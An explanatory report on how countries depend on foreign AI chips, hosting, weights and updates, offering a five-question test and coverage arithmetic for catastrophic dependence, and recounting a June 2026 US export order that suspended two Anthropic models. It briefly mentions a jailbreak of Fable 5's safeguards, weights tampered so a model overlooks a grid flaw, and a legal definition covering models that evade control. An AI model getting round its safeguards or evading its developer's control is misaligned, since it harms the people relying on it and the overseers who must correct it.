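# Which forms of national AI dependence matter for catastrophic risk, and which are merely economic

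## What a country relies on when its AI comes from abroad

Most countries use artificial intelligence (AI) that they neither build nor control. American companies design most of the specialised AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of them, and companies in the United States and China train almost every leading model. Everyone else buys chips, rents computing power or downloads finished models. *AI dependence* means reliance on AI inputs that a foreign government or firm can withhold, change or monitor. It became a pressing political issue in June 2026, when a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

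Dependence on foreign AI can merely cost a country money, through higher prices, lost output or a stalled project. It might also add to *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass death or of damage that a society cannot repair. To tell these apart, we need to know exactly what the country relies on, and we can see most of it by following a single request to an AI model.

### One request, from a ministry to a chip and back

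Suppose an energy ministry outside the United States and China worries about the software its national grid operator uses to balance supply and demand. An official copies part of the code into a chat window and asks an AI model to look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists power grids among the uses for which few countries would be comfortable with an adversary's technology. The ministry owns a laptop and an internet connection, but everything else comes from outside, and a foreign party can intervene in the hosting, the weights, the chips and the updates.

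The text travels over the network to a server, which it enters through an application programming interface (API), software that lets one program send requests to another. The supplier's software checks who is asking, from which country, and whether the account is in order. The server is in a *cloud region*, a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company (a company that rents out computing power) offers to customers as a single location. A European ministry would probably pick a region in Europe so that its data stays there, but a foreign company may still run the servers. According to *AI Chip Owners*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. So even if the server is a few kilometres from the ministry, the ministry's question may pass through two American firms, one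 that made the model and one that owns the server.

*Hosting* means running a model on one's own servers and letting others use it over a network. A host can refuse a request or stop serving a whole country. It can also monitor use. If a ministry uses a hosted model to look for weak points in a grid operator's source code, the host's machines handle both the code and the resulting list of weak points, unless the ministry has paid for special protections.

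The server holds the model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called *weights*. The developer sets them by *training*, which means running enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusting the numbers until it predicts the text well. A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom trained for South Korea's national programme, has 519 billion weights. Its main training run took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Using the finished weights to answer a request is called *inference*. The server turns the ministry's code into numbers, combines them with the weights to get the next fragment of a word, adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training happens mostly in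 one long burst, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. The weights of a *closed model* stay with its developer or the developer's hosts, and customers can only send it questions. This kind of access, through an API, was the most common form of release among the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with 45 models. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, so the ministry could run one on its own machines, where no host abroad could cut off its access or read its code. The developer could not take back the downloaded weights, though it may have trained unwelcome behaviour into them.

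Running a model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a single large disk drive, but to run the model the ministry has to load them into the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. The chips that trained A.X K1 hold about 140 gigabytes each, so loading Kimi K3 would take twenty of them, and serving a building full of officials would take more.

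Those chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. According to Stanford HAI, the American firm Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A foreign government can forbid the sale of the next batch, but it is less clear whether anyone abroad can stop a chip already in the ministry's basement from working.

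A month after getting her answer, the official asks the same thing about a new version of the code and gets a noticeably different sort of answer, because the supplier has replaced the weights, tightened a filter or retired the old model. The *update channel* is the route by which a supplier can change software or a model already in use. Owning the model does not permanently close this channel. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that a model that starts out fully domestic can pick up foreign dependencies as its owners keep updating it, retrain it on user feedback and connect it to outside services.

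### How few suppliers there are

The United States and China are usually said to hold 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The figure, which CNAS uses and Woodward and Rogoyski repeat, comes from a single count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI. In May 2025, that count put about three quarters of the clusters' performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, relies on the same split.

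Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer estimate based on customs records and Chinese production data, finds that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves some 18 per cent for everyone else, compared with 10 per cent in the older count. The older count covers big clusters and the newer one tracks chip flows, so the difference does not necessarily show a trend.

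Even 18 per cent overstates the rest of the world's share, because these figures record where chips went, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. China's holdings are harder to estimate because the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. A separate Epoch AI report estimates that these were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

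Hosting is about as concentrated. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of global cloud computing exports, and Song and colleagues count only 32 countries with data centres built for AI. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the results of a census of GPUs in public clouds, begun by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which divides countries into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with none.

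Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable model releases in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. The list is hand-picked rather than complete, so a difference of one or two means little, but the overall order is clear.

The United States still relies heavily on Asian factories for chipmaking, memory and packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one part). Taiwan's chipmakers in turn need foreign equipment, software and energy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory.

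### What national programmes actually buy

Governments have responded with *sovereign AI*, national programmes to bring chips, models or hosting under domestic control. The CNAS index counts government-backed projects with material public money behind them. It listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it came out in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's compilers. The August update, with data to June, listed 184 projects in 67 countries.

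CNAS reports that more than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner. Four fifths of those, or about half of all such projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS argues that a government that builds its own data centres to get away from American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another."

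The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August. However, projects without a listed foreign partner may still rely on foreign components. The index entry for A.X K1 names eleven partners, all Korean, but the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

Reliance on foreign weights is more mixed. Most model projects that disclose a starting point take a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local data, and three fifths of those foreign bases are American, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Almost no projects built on Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries now do. About 40 per cent of model projects train from scratch, a record share. These models are small by current standards. Around two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, at most a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

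American companies have noticed the demand and sell their own "sovereign" products. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the packages sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concluded that they increase local control but often rearrange dependence instead of ending it. Microsoft and Amazon promise European customers that they will go to court against any order to suspend their services there. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that a data centre in Europe remains within reach of American law if an American company runs it.

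### Three countries, layer by layer

The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and land, and together with Japan it accounts for nearly two thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, by CNAS's count. Its Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud cost $3.54 billion and comes with a promise that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate, but Oracle runs it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The country depends less on foreign model weights because it has its own family of models, Falcon, though it also uses Alibaba's Qwen as a base. Using a Chinese model is a little at odds with its agreement with Washington. Song and colleagues note that the Emirates accepted US export controls and limits on collaboration with China in return for American computing power.

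France is close to the opposite case. Open-weight models from the French developer Mistral tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for other countries' national models, after those of the American company Meta, so other countries depend on France. France also has publicly owned machines, including the Adastra supercomputer in Montpellier, where a national computing agency decides who gets time. A French ministry could therefore keep the weights, the hosting and the timing of updates in French hands. But Adastra relies on American hardware. Its AI partition, which opened in 2024, consists of 112 AMD processors in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine, which provide limited computing capacity.

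India has eleven sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, and is one of the few jurisdictions with working programmes for all three of computing, models and data. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 it showed two domestic models, Sarvam and Param2. It still buys its best chips abroad. Epoch AI lists Nvidia as the supplier for a one-gigawatt data centre that the conglomerate Reliance plans in Gujarat. Singh and Sengupta, writing a few months before the summit, found that India also had no coordinated way to manage models after release, which includes updating them, correcting biases and checking how they behave in use. Without such checks, a state that owns a model may not know how an update has changed it.

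Whether India, France or the Emirates depends on foreign AI therefore varies by layer, and how much the dependence matters depends on what the AI is used for. If the American host cut off the energy ministry tonight, the check on the grid software would have to wait, or a weaker model would do it less well. That would be a nuisance and perhaps a security problem. It would be more serious if the same model were helping to run the grid in midwinter, or if someone had altered its weights so that it overlooked a particular flaw in the code.

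## How to tell a catastrophic dependence from a costly one

Before a government can sort its dependences, it has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Published definitions vary widely. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) sets a very high threshold. It counts a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, but not one that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. Bostrom and Cirkovic leave the range in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off.

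That threshold makes sense for people who worry about humanity as a whole, but it is of little use to a single government. Norway has fewer than six million inhabitants, so all of them could die without reaching the figure for deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic also chart risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and they place genocide among the local risks, outside the corner reserved for global catastrophes.

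California's legislature chose a much lower bar for Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models. According to the full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will play a real part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over one billion dollars. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

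- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

There is nothing special about the number 50. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysis describes, had 100.

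Without that list, the billion-dollar figure would count ordinary outages as catastrophes. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost large American companies over five billion dollars, by one insurer's estimate. The law's sum is already high relative to its number of victims, at twenty million dollars per person compared with one million in both of Bostrom and Cirkovic's pairs. The problem is that money is a poor measure here, because a rich economy can lose a billion dollars in an afternoon of stopped work and earn much of it back by the end of the month.

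Another reason SB 53 is a poor guide to dependence is that it covers harm from what a model does. A model that stops working does none of the three things the law lists, however many people were relying on it. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so even with a longer list, a lawful American order that cut off a foreign hospital system would fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

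A dependence is catastrophic if losing an AI input, or receiving a corrupted one, could lead to mass death or to damage that a society cannot repair. For a country assessing its own dependence, financial loss is best left out of this test, and mass death might begin in the thousands. A recession would not qualify unless it ended in famine or the collapse of the state. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order, so the assessment should include harm that follows the first system's failure.

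### Older ideas about dependence

Political scientists developed most of the vocabulary of dependence by studying oil, trade and banking. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. *Sensitivity* is how much an outside change hurts a country before it has had time to adjust its policies. *Vulnerability* is how much the change still hurts after the country has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that each import a third of their oil are about equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost and the other has no wells, the second is far more vulnerable.

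The American order of June 2026 showed sensitivity to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their daily operations stopped mid-task. A firm that could move the work to another company's model within a week was sensitive to the order but not very vulnerable to it. A tax office would be both sensitive and vulnerable if it had one foreign model built into all its systems, no chips to run a downloaded one and no staff who remembered the old procedure. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that this vulnerability tends to build up unnoticed in code, contracts and procurement systems, and that policymakers usually notice it late.

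In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman asked what the stronger country gets out of such a relationship and described two ways in which trade adds to power. The *supply effect* is the strength a country gains from the goods themselves, especially if it stockpiles them or buys from partners it trusts. The *influence effect* is the hold it gains over partners who would find it hard to do without the trade. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the supply effect today in the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

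A single AI deal can have both effects. When the United Arab Emirates buys American chips, it gains a supply effect because it has working machines on its own territory even if the next shipment never comes. The United States gains influence, and it got the Emirates to accept its conditions on exports and on China without cutting anything off.

The influence effect depends on more than the size of an economy. The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper in which the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economic weight would suggest. Their result covers trade as a whole, and the ranking would presumably look different in AI, where five American companies own most of the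 world's computing power.

These writers mostly considered pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks, such as the system banks use to send each other payment messages. Large networks tend to develop a few very well-connected hubs. Newcomers prefer to join where everyone else already is, a hub gets cheaper and more useful as it grows, and leaving is worthwhile only if many others leave at the same time. Companies build hubs to make money, but a state with physical or legal jurisdiction over one gains two kinds of power over everyone who uses it.

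Control of a hub can give a state two powers. Farrell and Newman call the power to restrict or penalise other people's use of the hub the *chokepoint effect*, and the power to learn from what passes through it the *panopticon effect*. A state also needs laws and agencies that let it use its position, so some states have only one of these powers. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that served international trade and made detailed plans to use it against enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

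Woodward and Rogoyski read the June 2026 order as a chokepoint closing, except that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. The energy ministry that pasted its grid operator's code into a chat window exposed itself to the panopticon effect, because an American agency with the legal power to read the host's traffic could learn where the grid is weak without breaking into anything. Neither effect applies to a ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

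All of this helps to identify who has power over whom, but it does not show whether anybody would die. A state with tight control over another country's advertising industry, for example, might be able to do no more harm than put some agencies out of business. Measures of self-sufficiency have a similar limit. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes two: the share of a nation's AI computing power that is its own and its share of frontier models in each generation. A country could score close to zero on both and lose nothing vital in a cut-off, while a country that scored well could still have its one foreign system in the control room of a dam.

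### A five-question test

The test that follows is this text's own synthesis of these ideas with the definition of catastrophe above. For each thing a country does with foreign AI, a government would ask:

1. Does the function prevent or contain mass harm?
2. Would harm begin before a substitute works?
3. Could a foreign party cause the loss on purpose, or could one fault cause it everywhere at once?
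4. Is the loss likelier in a crisis?
5. Would the loss remove safety oversight, meaning the government's ability to test, inspect, stop and be warned about dangerous AI systems?

A dependence matters for catastrophic risk if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes and the answer to 3 or 4 is also yes. A yes to question 5 is enough on its own. "Loss" includes getting wrong answers from a model that someone has tampered with, as well as getting no answers.

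One way to show that a test like this needs all of its questions is to look for cases where dropping one would give a silly result.

Suppose every online clothes shop in a country uses one American model to set prices and deal with customers. An order from Washington could cut off the model overnight, most likely during a political quarrel, and the shops would need months to replace it. They would lose a lot of money and some would close. Only the answer to question 1 keeps this off the list of catastrophic dependences. Most national AI dependence probably looks like this, so a country can be extremely dependent without being in much danger of catastrophe.

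Now suppose a water utility uses a hosted foreign model to plan its chlorine purchases. Without chlorine, large numbers of people would get sick, so the function passes question 1. A foreign government could withdraw the model, and would be more likely to do so in a crisis. But the utility keeps six weeks of chlorine in its tanks and can go back to a spreadsheet in one week. The dependence fails only question 2, but it would be odd to call it a catastrophic risk.

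The example of hospitals shows why a catastrophic dependence must meet at least one of the conditions in questions 3 and 4. Suppose each hospital runs its own copy of a model that warns nurses about dangerous drug doses. Occasionally a machine breaks at one hospital, at a random time, and patients there are at greater risk for a few hours. Somebody may die, but the losses are scattered, and a neighbouring hospital can take patients or lend staff. If all the machines failed on the same morning, there would be no unaffected neighbour to help.

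Question 3 is enough to judge that last situation. For example, a supplier could send a faulty update to every grid control room in the country on a mild April day, when no crisis has made a fault more likely. Because every region would have the same fault, none could help another, and the result might be a national blackout.

The answer to question 4 can also be yes when the answer to question 3 is no. Suppose a health service rents computing capacity for its emergency triage from dozens of small hosts in different countries. None of them could do much damage by pulling out, and they share no software that could fail in all of them together. Then a pandemic arrives, every health service on the continent needs the same capacity in the same week, and there isn't enough, though no one intended a shortage. Face masks ran short in the same way in March 2020.

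The fifth question differs from the others because it concerns harm that the loss of access does not itself cause. Suppose a government institute tests new foreign models to see whether they would help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer withdraws the institute's access. No power station stops and no patient goes untreated, so the dependence fails question 1, as an ordinary service would. But the government has lost its chance to discover a danger before the public is exposed to it.

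Access for testing can also be easier to lose than access for ordinary use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published in July 2026. The testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Paying customers do not get such versions, so a government needs the developer's cooperation to test them, and a foreign developer or its government can end that cooperation.

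Question 1 is the hardest to answer, especially for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence, since a country will fall behind if its attackers have them and its defenders don't. Ransomware has already halted health services, and in 2022 an attack on Costa Rica's government led it to declare a national emergency. But Woodward and Rogoyski also call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A state that lost its frontier models could still do a good deal to protect itself by fixing these. For now, the answer for cyber defence is a qualified yes at most, but it becomes firmer as models get better at finding previously unknown flaws.

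The test does not estimate probabilities. Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the severity of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, and questions 3 and 4 are only crude stand-ins for probability. A hostile cut-off by a close ally, for example, may be possible but very unlikely. The test identifies the dependences that deserve a proper estimate, and two simple calculations help to make one.

### Uncovered time

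Question 2 is really about two lengths of time. *Buffer time* is how long a function keeps working after supply stops. *Substitution time* is how long it takes to put a working replacement in place. The gap between them is the time during which nothing protects people:

uncovered time = max(0, substitution time − buffer time)

The maximum is there because a function with more buffer than it needs isn't better than safe. The water utility has a buffer of 42 days and a substitution time of 7, so its uncovered time is zero. Compare a grid operator whose staff can balance supply and demand by hand for six hours before exhaustion leads to serious mistakes, and who needs three days to install another system. The uncovered time is 72 minus 6, or 66 hours. (These figures, like the others in the examples here, are invented.)

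The same uncovered time can do very different amounts of harm. Sixty-six hours without grid control in January could kill many people, while 66 hours without next winter's flu forecast would do no noticeable harm. Uncovered time also changes with circumstances. In a cold snap, operators might keep the grid running for two hours instead of six, and if half the continent is looking for the same replacement, installing it might take ten days, leaving 238 hours uncovered. The crisis figures are the ones that matter, though figures for a calm week are easier to collect. Buffers can also shrink unintentionally, because staff who never balance the grid by hand forget how to.

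Tampering makes the calculation worse because it can go unnoticed. When a model stops working, its users know and can start replacing it. If someone has altered its weights so that it overlooks one flaw in the grid's software, its answers still look fine. Substitution time then includes the time it takes to notice the tampering, which could be months, and there may be no buffer.

A government can make its reserves last longer or reduce the time it needs to switch to a substitute. Oil importers did the first after the 1973 oil crisis, when industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency, whose members have to hold emergency reserves, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. AI is harder to stockpile because a ministry can't store answers to questions nobody has asked yet, but it can keep the weights and chips needed to produce them,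 and people who know how to run both.

Satellite navigation is an example of the second approach. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Europe responded by paying for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China built or revived their own systems too, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A phone that already receives both GPS and Galileo has a substitution time of about zero. This is the best kind of backup and the most expensive, since the second system has to be running before anyone needs it.

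### Losing the largest supplier

Engineers who run power and gas networks plan for the loss of their biggest single source. They call this the N-1 rule, for a system of N parts with one missing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017), on the security of gas supply, applies it to whole countries. Zaccarelli (2018) gives the formula:

N − 1 (%) = (EP + S + P + LNG − I) ÷ D × 100

EP, S, P and LNG are the maximum amounts of gas that can be supplied per day through border pipelines (EP), from storage (S), from domestic production (P) and from liquefied gas terminals (LNG). I is the capacity of the largest single piece of infrastructure, and D is the level of daily demand reached about once in twenty years. If the result is at least 100 per cent, the country can lose that piece of infrastructure on such a day and still meet demand.

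One rule in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2016)52* (2016), the proposal that led to the regulation, applies especially well to AI. It counts several pieces of infrastructure as one if they connect to a common upstream or downstream pipeline and cannot be operated separately. Two American AI companies are separate businesses, so a bankruptcy or software fault at one need not affect the other. But an order from Washington could cut off both, so they count as one supplier when assessing that risk.

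Another feature of the gas formula carries over badly. It measures what the pipes could carry, and a pipeline counts in full even if the country at the other end has stopped selling. An AI version that counted data centres on national soil would make the same mistake, because a foreign company may run them. It makes more sense to count supply by who can stop it:

coverage (%) = (total supply − largest supply that one party or one fault could remove) ÷ peak critical demand × 100

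Critical demand here means only the AI capacity a country needs for functions that pass question 1, so it excludes the capacity the clothes shops use.

Suppose a country's critical functions need 100 units of AI capacity at their peak. The country can get 70 from one American firm, 40 from another, and 25 from its own machines. The total of 135 seems to leave a comfortable margin.

| What the country loses | Supply left | Critical demand | Coverage |
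|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135 | 100 | 135% |
| Firm A | 65 | 100 | 65% |
| All American supply | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| All American supply, with fallback plans in place | 25 | 20 | 125% |

The country fails even the mild version of the exercise, in which only firm A drops out. It would pass if it added a third American supplier with 50 units, because losing A would then leave 115 units, or 115 per cent coverage. But a government order covering all three firms would still leave only 25 per cent. Spreading contracts across firms therefore protects a buyer against faults, but very little against government orders.

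The last row of the table shows a much better result without any new supply. It uses an idea from the gas rules, which let a country subtract the demand it can cut in a disruption if the cuts are large enough and come in time. The fallback plans remove 80 of the 100 units. Hospitals go back to paper for some tasks, the grid operator runs a smaller model with wider safety margins, and offices wait. The 25 domestic units are enough to cover the remaining 20, which are essential.

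People still have to write and practise the plans, and the 80 units of work they replace will go slower and worse for as long as the cut-off lasts. The plans also have to take effect in time. If the hospitals need four days to find the paper forms and remember how to fill them in, coverage stays at 25 per cent for those four days. The margin is also thin, because if the plans cut critical demand only to 30 units, coverage drops to 83 per cent.

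The figure of 25 domestic units may also be too high. If the units run downloaded weights on chips the country already owns, they should keep working after an American order, at least until the hardware wears out. If they are located in the country but need a daily licence check from a server in Virginia, the true number might be zero, in which case no fallback plan that still needs AI would work.

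García-Herrero and Dutta reach a similar conclusion from the political side. They recommend a deliberately small domestic or shared fallback, big enough to keep critical work going and to negotiate from, and they claim only that it would make dependence reversible. Their "N-2 problem" is the position of every state except the United States and China, and is unrelated to the engineering rule. The numbers above support them up to a point. Twenty-five units would be far too few for an independent AI industry, but quite useful in an emergency if someone has worked out beforehand which 20 units matter.

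Neither calculation helps much with question 5. A government that loses hosted AI can run a weaker model at home, which is good enough for many purposes. But if it loses the ability to test a particular foreign model that might be dangerous, testing a different one is no substitute. The loss lasts until someone restores access or the weights become public, so the substitution time has no upper limit.

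## Foreign hosting: access that can be withdrawn by order

A government that relies on a model hosted abroad has almost no buffer time if access is cut off. The supplier controls the account, the servers and the weights, and withdrawing any one of them stops the service. Chips that an energy ministry had bought, or weights that it had downloaded, would normally keep working, but a ministry that rents access may learn of a cut-off only when its next request returns an error. Any remaining buffer comes from the work itself, for instance from staff who can check the grid code by hand for a while.

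This kind of cut-off also takes little effort to impose, since it doesn't require turning ships around or sending inspectors. A *kill switch* is any legal or technical means by which an outside party can stop an AI system in use. In June 2026 the US government used a letter as a kill switch.

### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards against use in hacking and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations, so that they could find software flaws before attackers did.

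At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

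The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since a billing address is weak evidence of citizenship. Although the order did not require it to cut off Americans, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night and kept its other models available.

The two sides still disagree about whether there was an emergency. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*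 (2026), published the same evening, described a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested the claim. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic is an interested party, but it named the models, which makes its findings easier to disprove if they are false. The government has disclosed much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported, and said that the assessment was done elsewhere in the department.

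The government did get a change to the product. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Every organisation on it was American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. A Canadian engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at a listed American utility but not at a Canadian one. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back for users worldwide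 on 1 July, after about eighteen days. Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it.

### Is using a model abroad an export?

Lutnick relied on export law, which normally works slowly and in public. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a type of item, sets the licence rules for it and applies them to every seller. BIS can instead use an *"is informed" letter* to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Before June, BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no such review took place in Anthropic's case.

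*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second ground justifies barring a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide licence requirement on this basis as unprecedented.

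Export rules apply a separate concept, the *deemed export*, to foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country. This makes sense for an engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, since anyone with the weights has the model, but a customer who types a question receives only text.

BIS had long held that remote use is not an export. It said so in advisory opinions about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and businesses had relied on them. In a 2016 rule it added that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also draws a comparison with *object code*, the form of a program that a machine runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer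 can work back from it to the source code.

The government has two possible replies. The first is *distillation*, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. With enough questions, a foreign laboratory could copy part of the model's ability without obtaining the weights. The object-code comparison counts against this reply, because extraction there is also slow and imperfect. The second, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something the rules already cover, such as hacking tools. That could justify blocking some answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing, which was the point in dispute.

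Lutnick's order may not have covered remote use. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country by any means. That could be read as covering only the weights, but Anthropic read it as covering customers.

The order's legal basis was therefore doubtful, but this didn't help anyone who had lost access, because a company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to rely on the narrower reading. The American firm Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A cloud company's promise to challenge such orders in court offers some protection against a long ban, but little against an order that takes effect on a Friday evening, unless a judge suspends it that weekend.

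Congress may remove the doubt with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, five months before the letter (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located somewhere else, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. IAPS reads this definition as broad enough to cover AI models sold as a service.

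The Senate's much narrower version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. The difference matters to allies because the House text would give Washington clear authority to stop a French ministry from using an American model, while the Senate text would give it no such power.

### What users abroad lost

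Among foreign governments, the European Union suffered the clearest loss. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended the offer within days. Chatham House also counts foreign cyber defenders and safety institutes among those shut out. Excluding the institutes raises a separate oversight problem. Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" but gave no example of a defence that failed.

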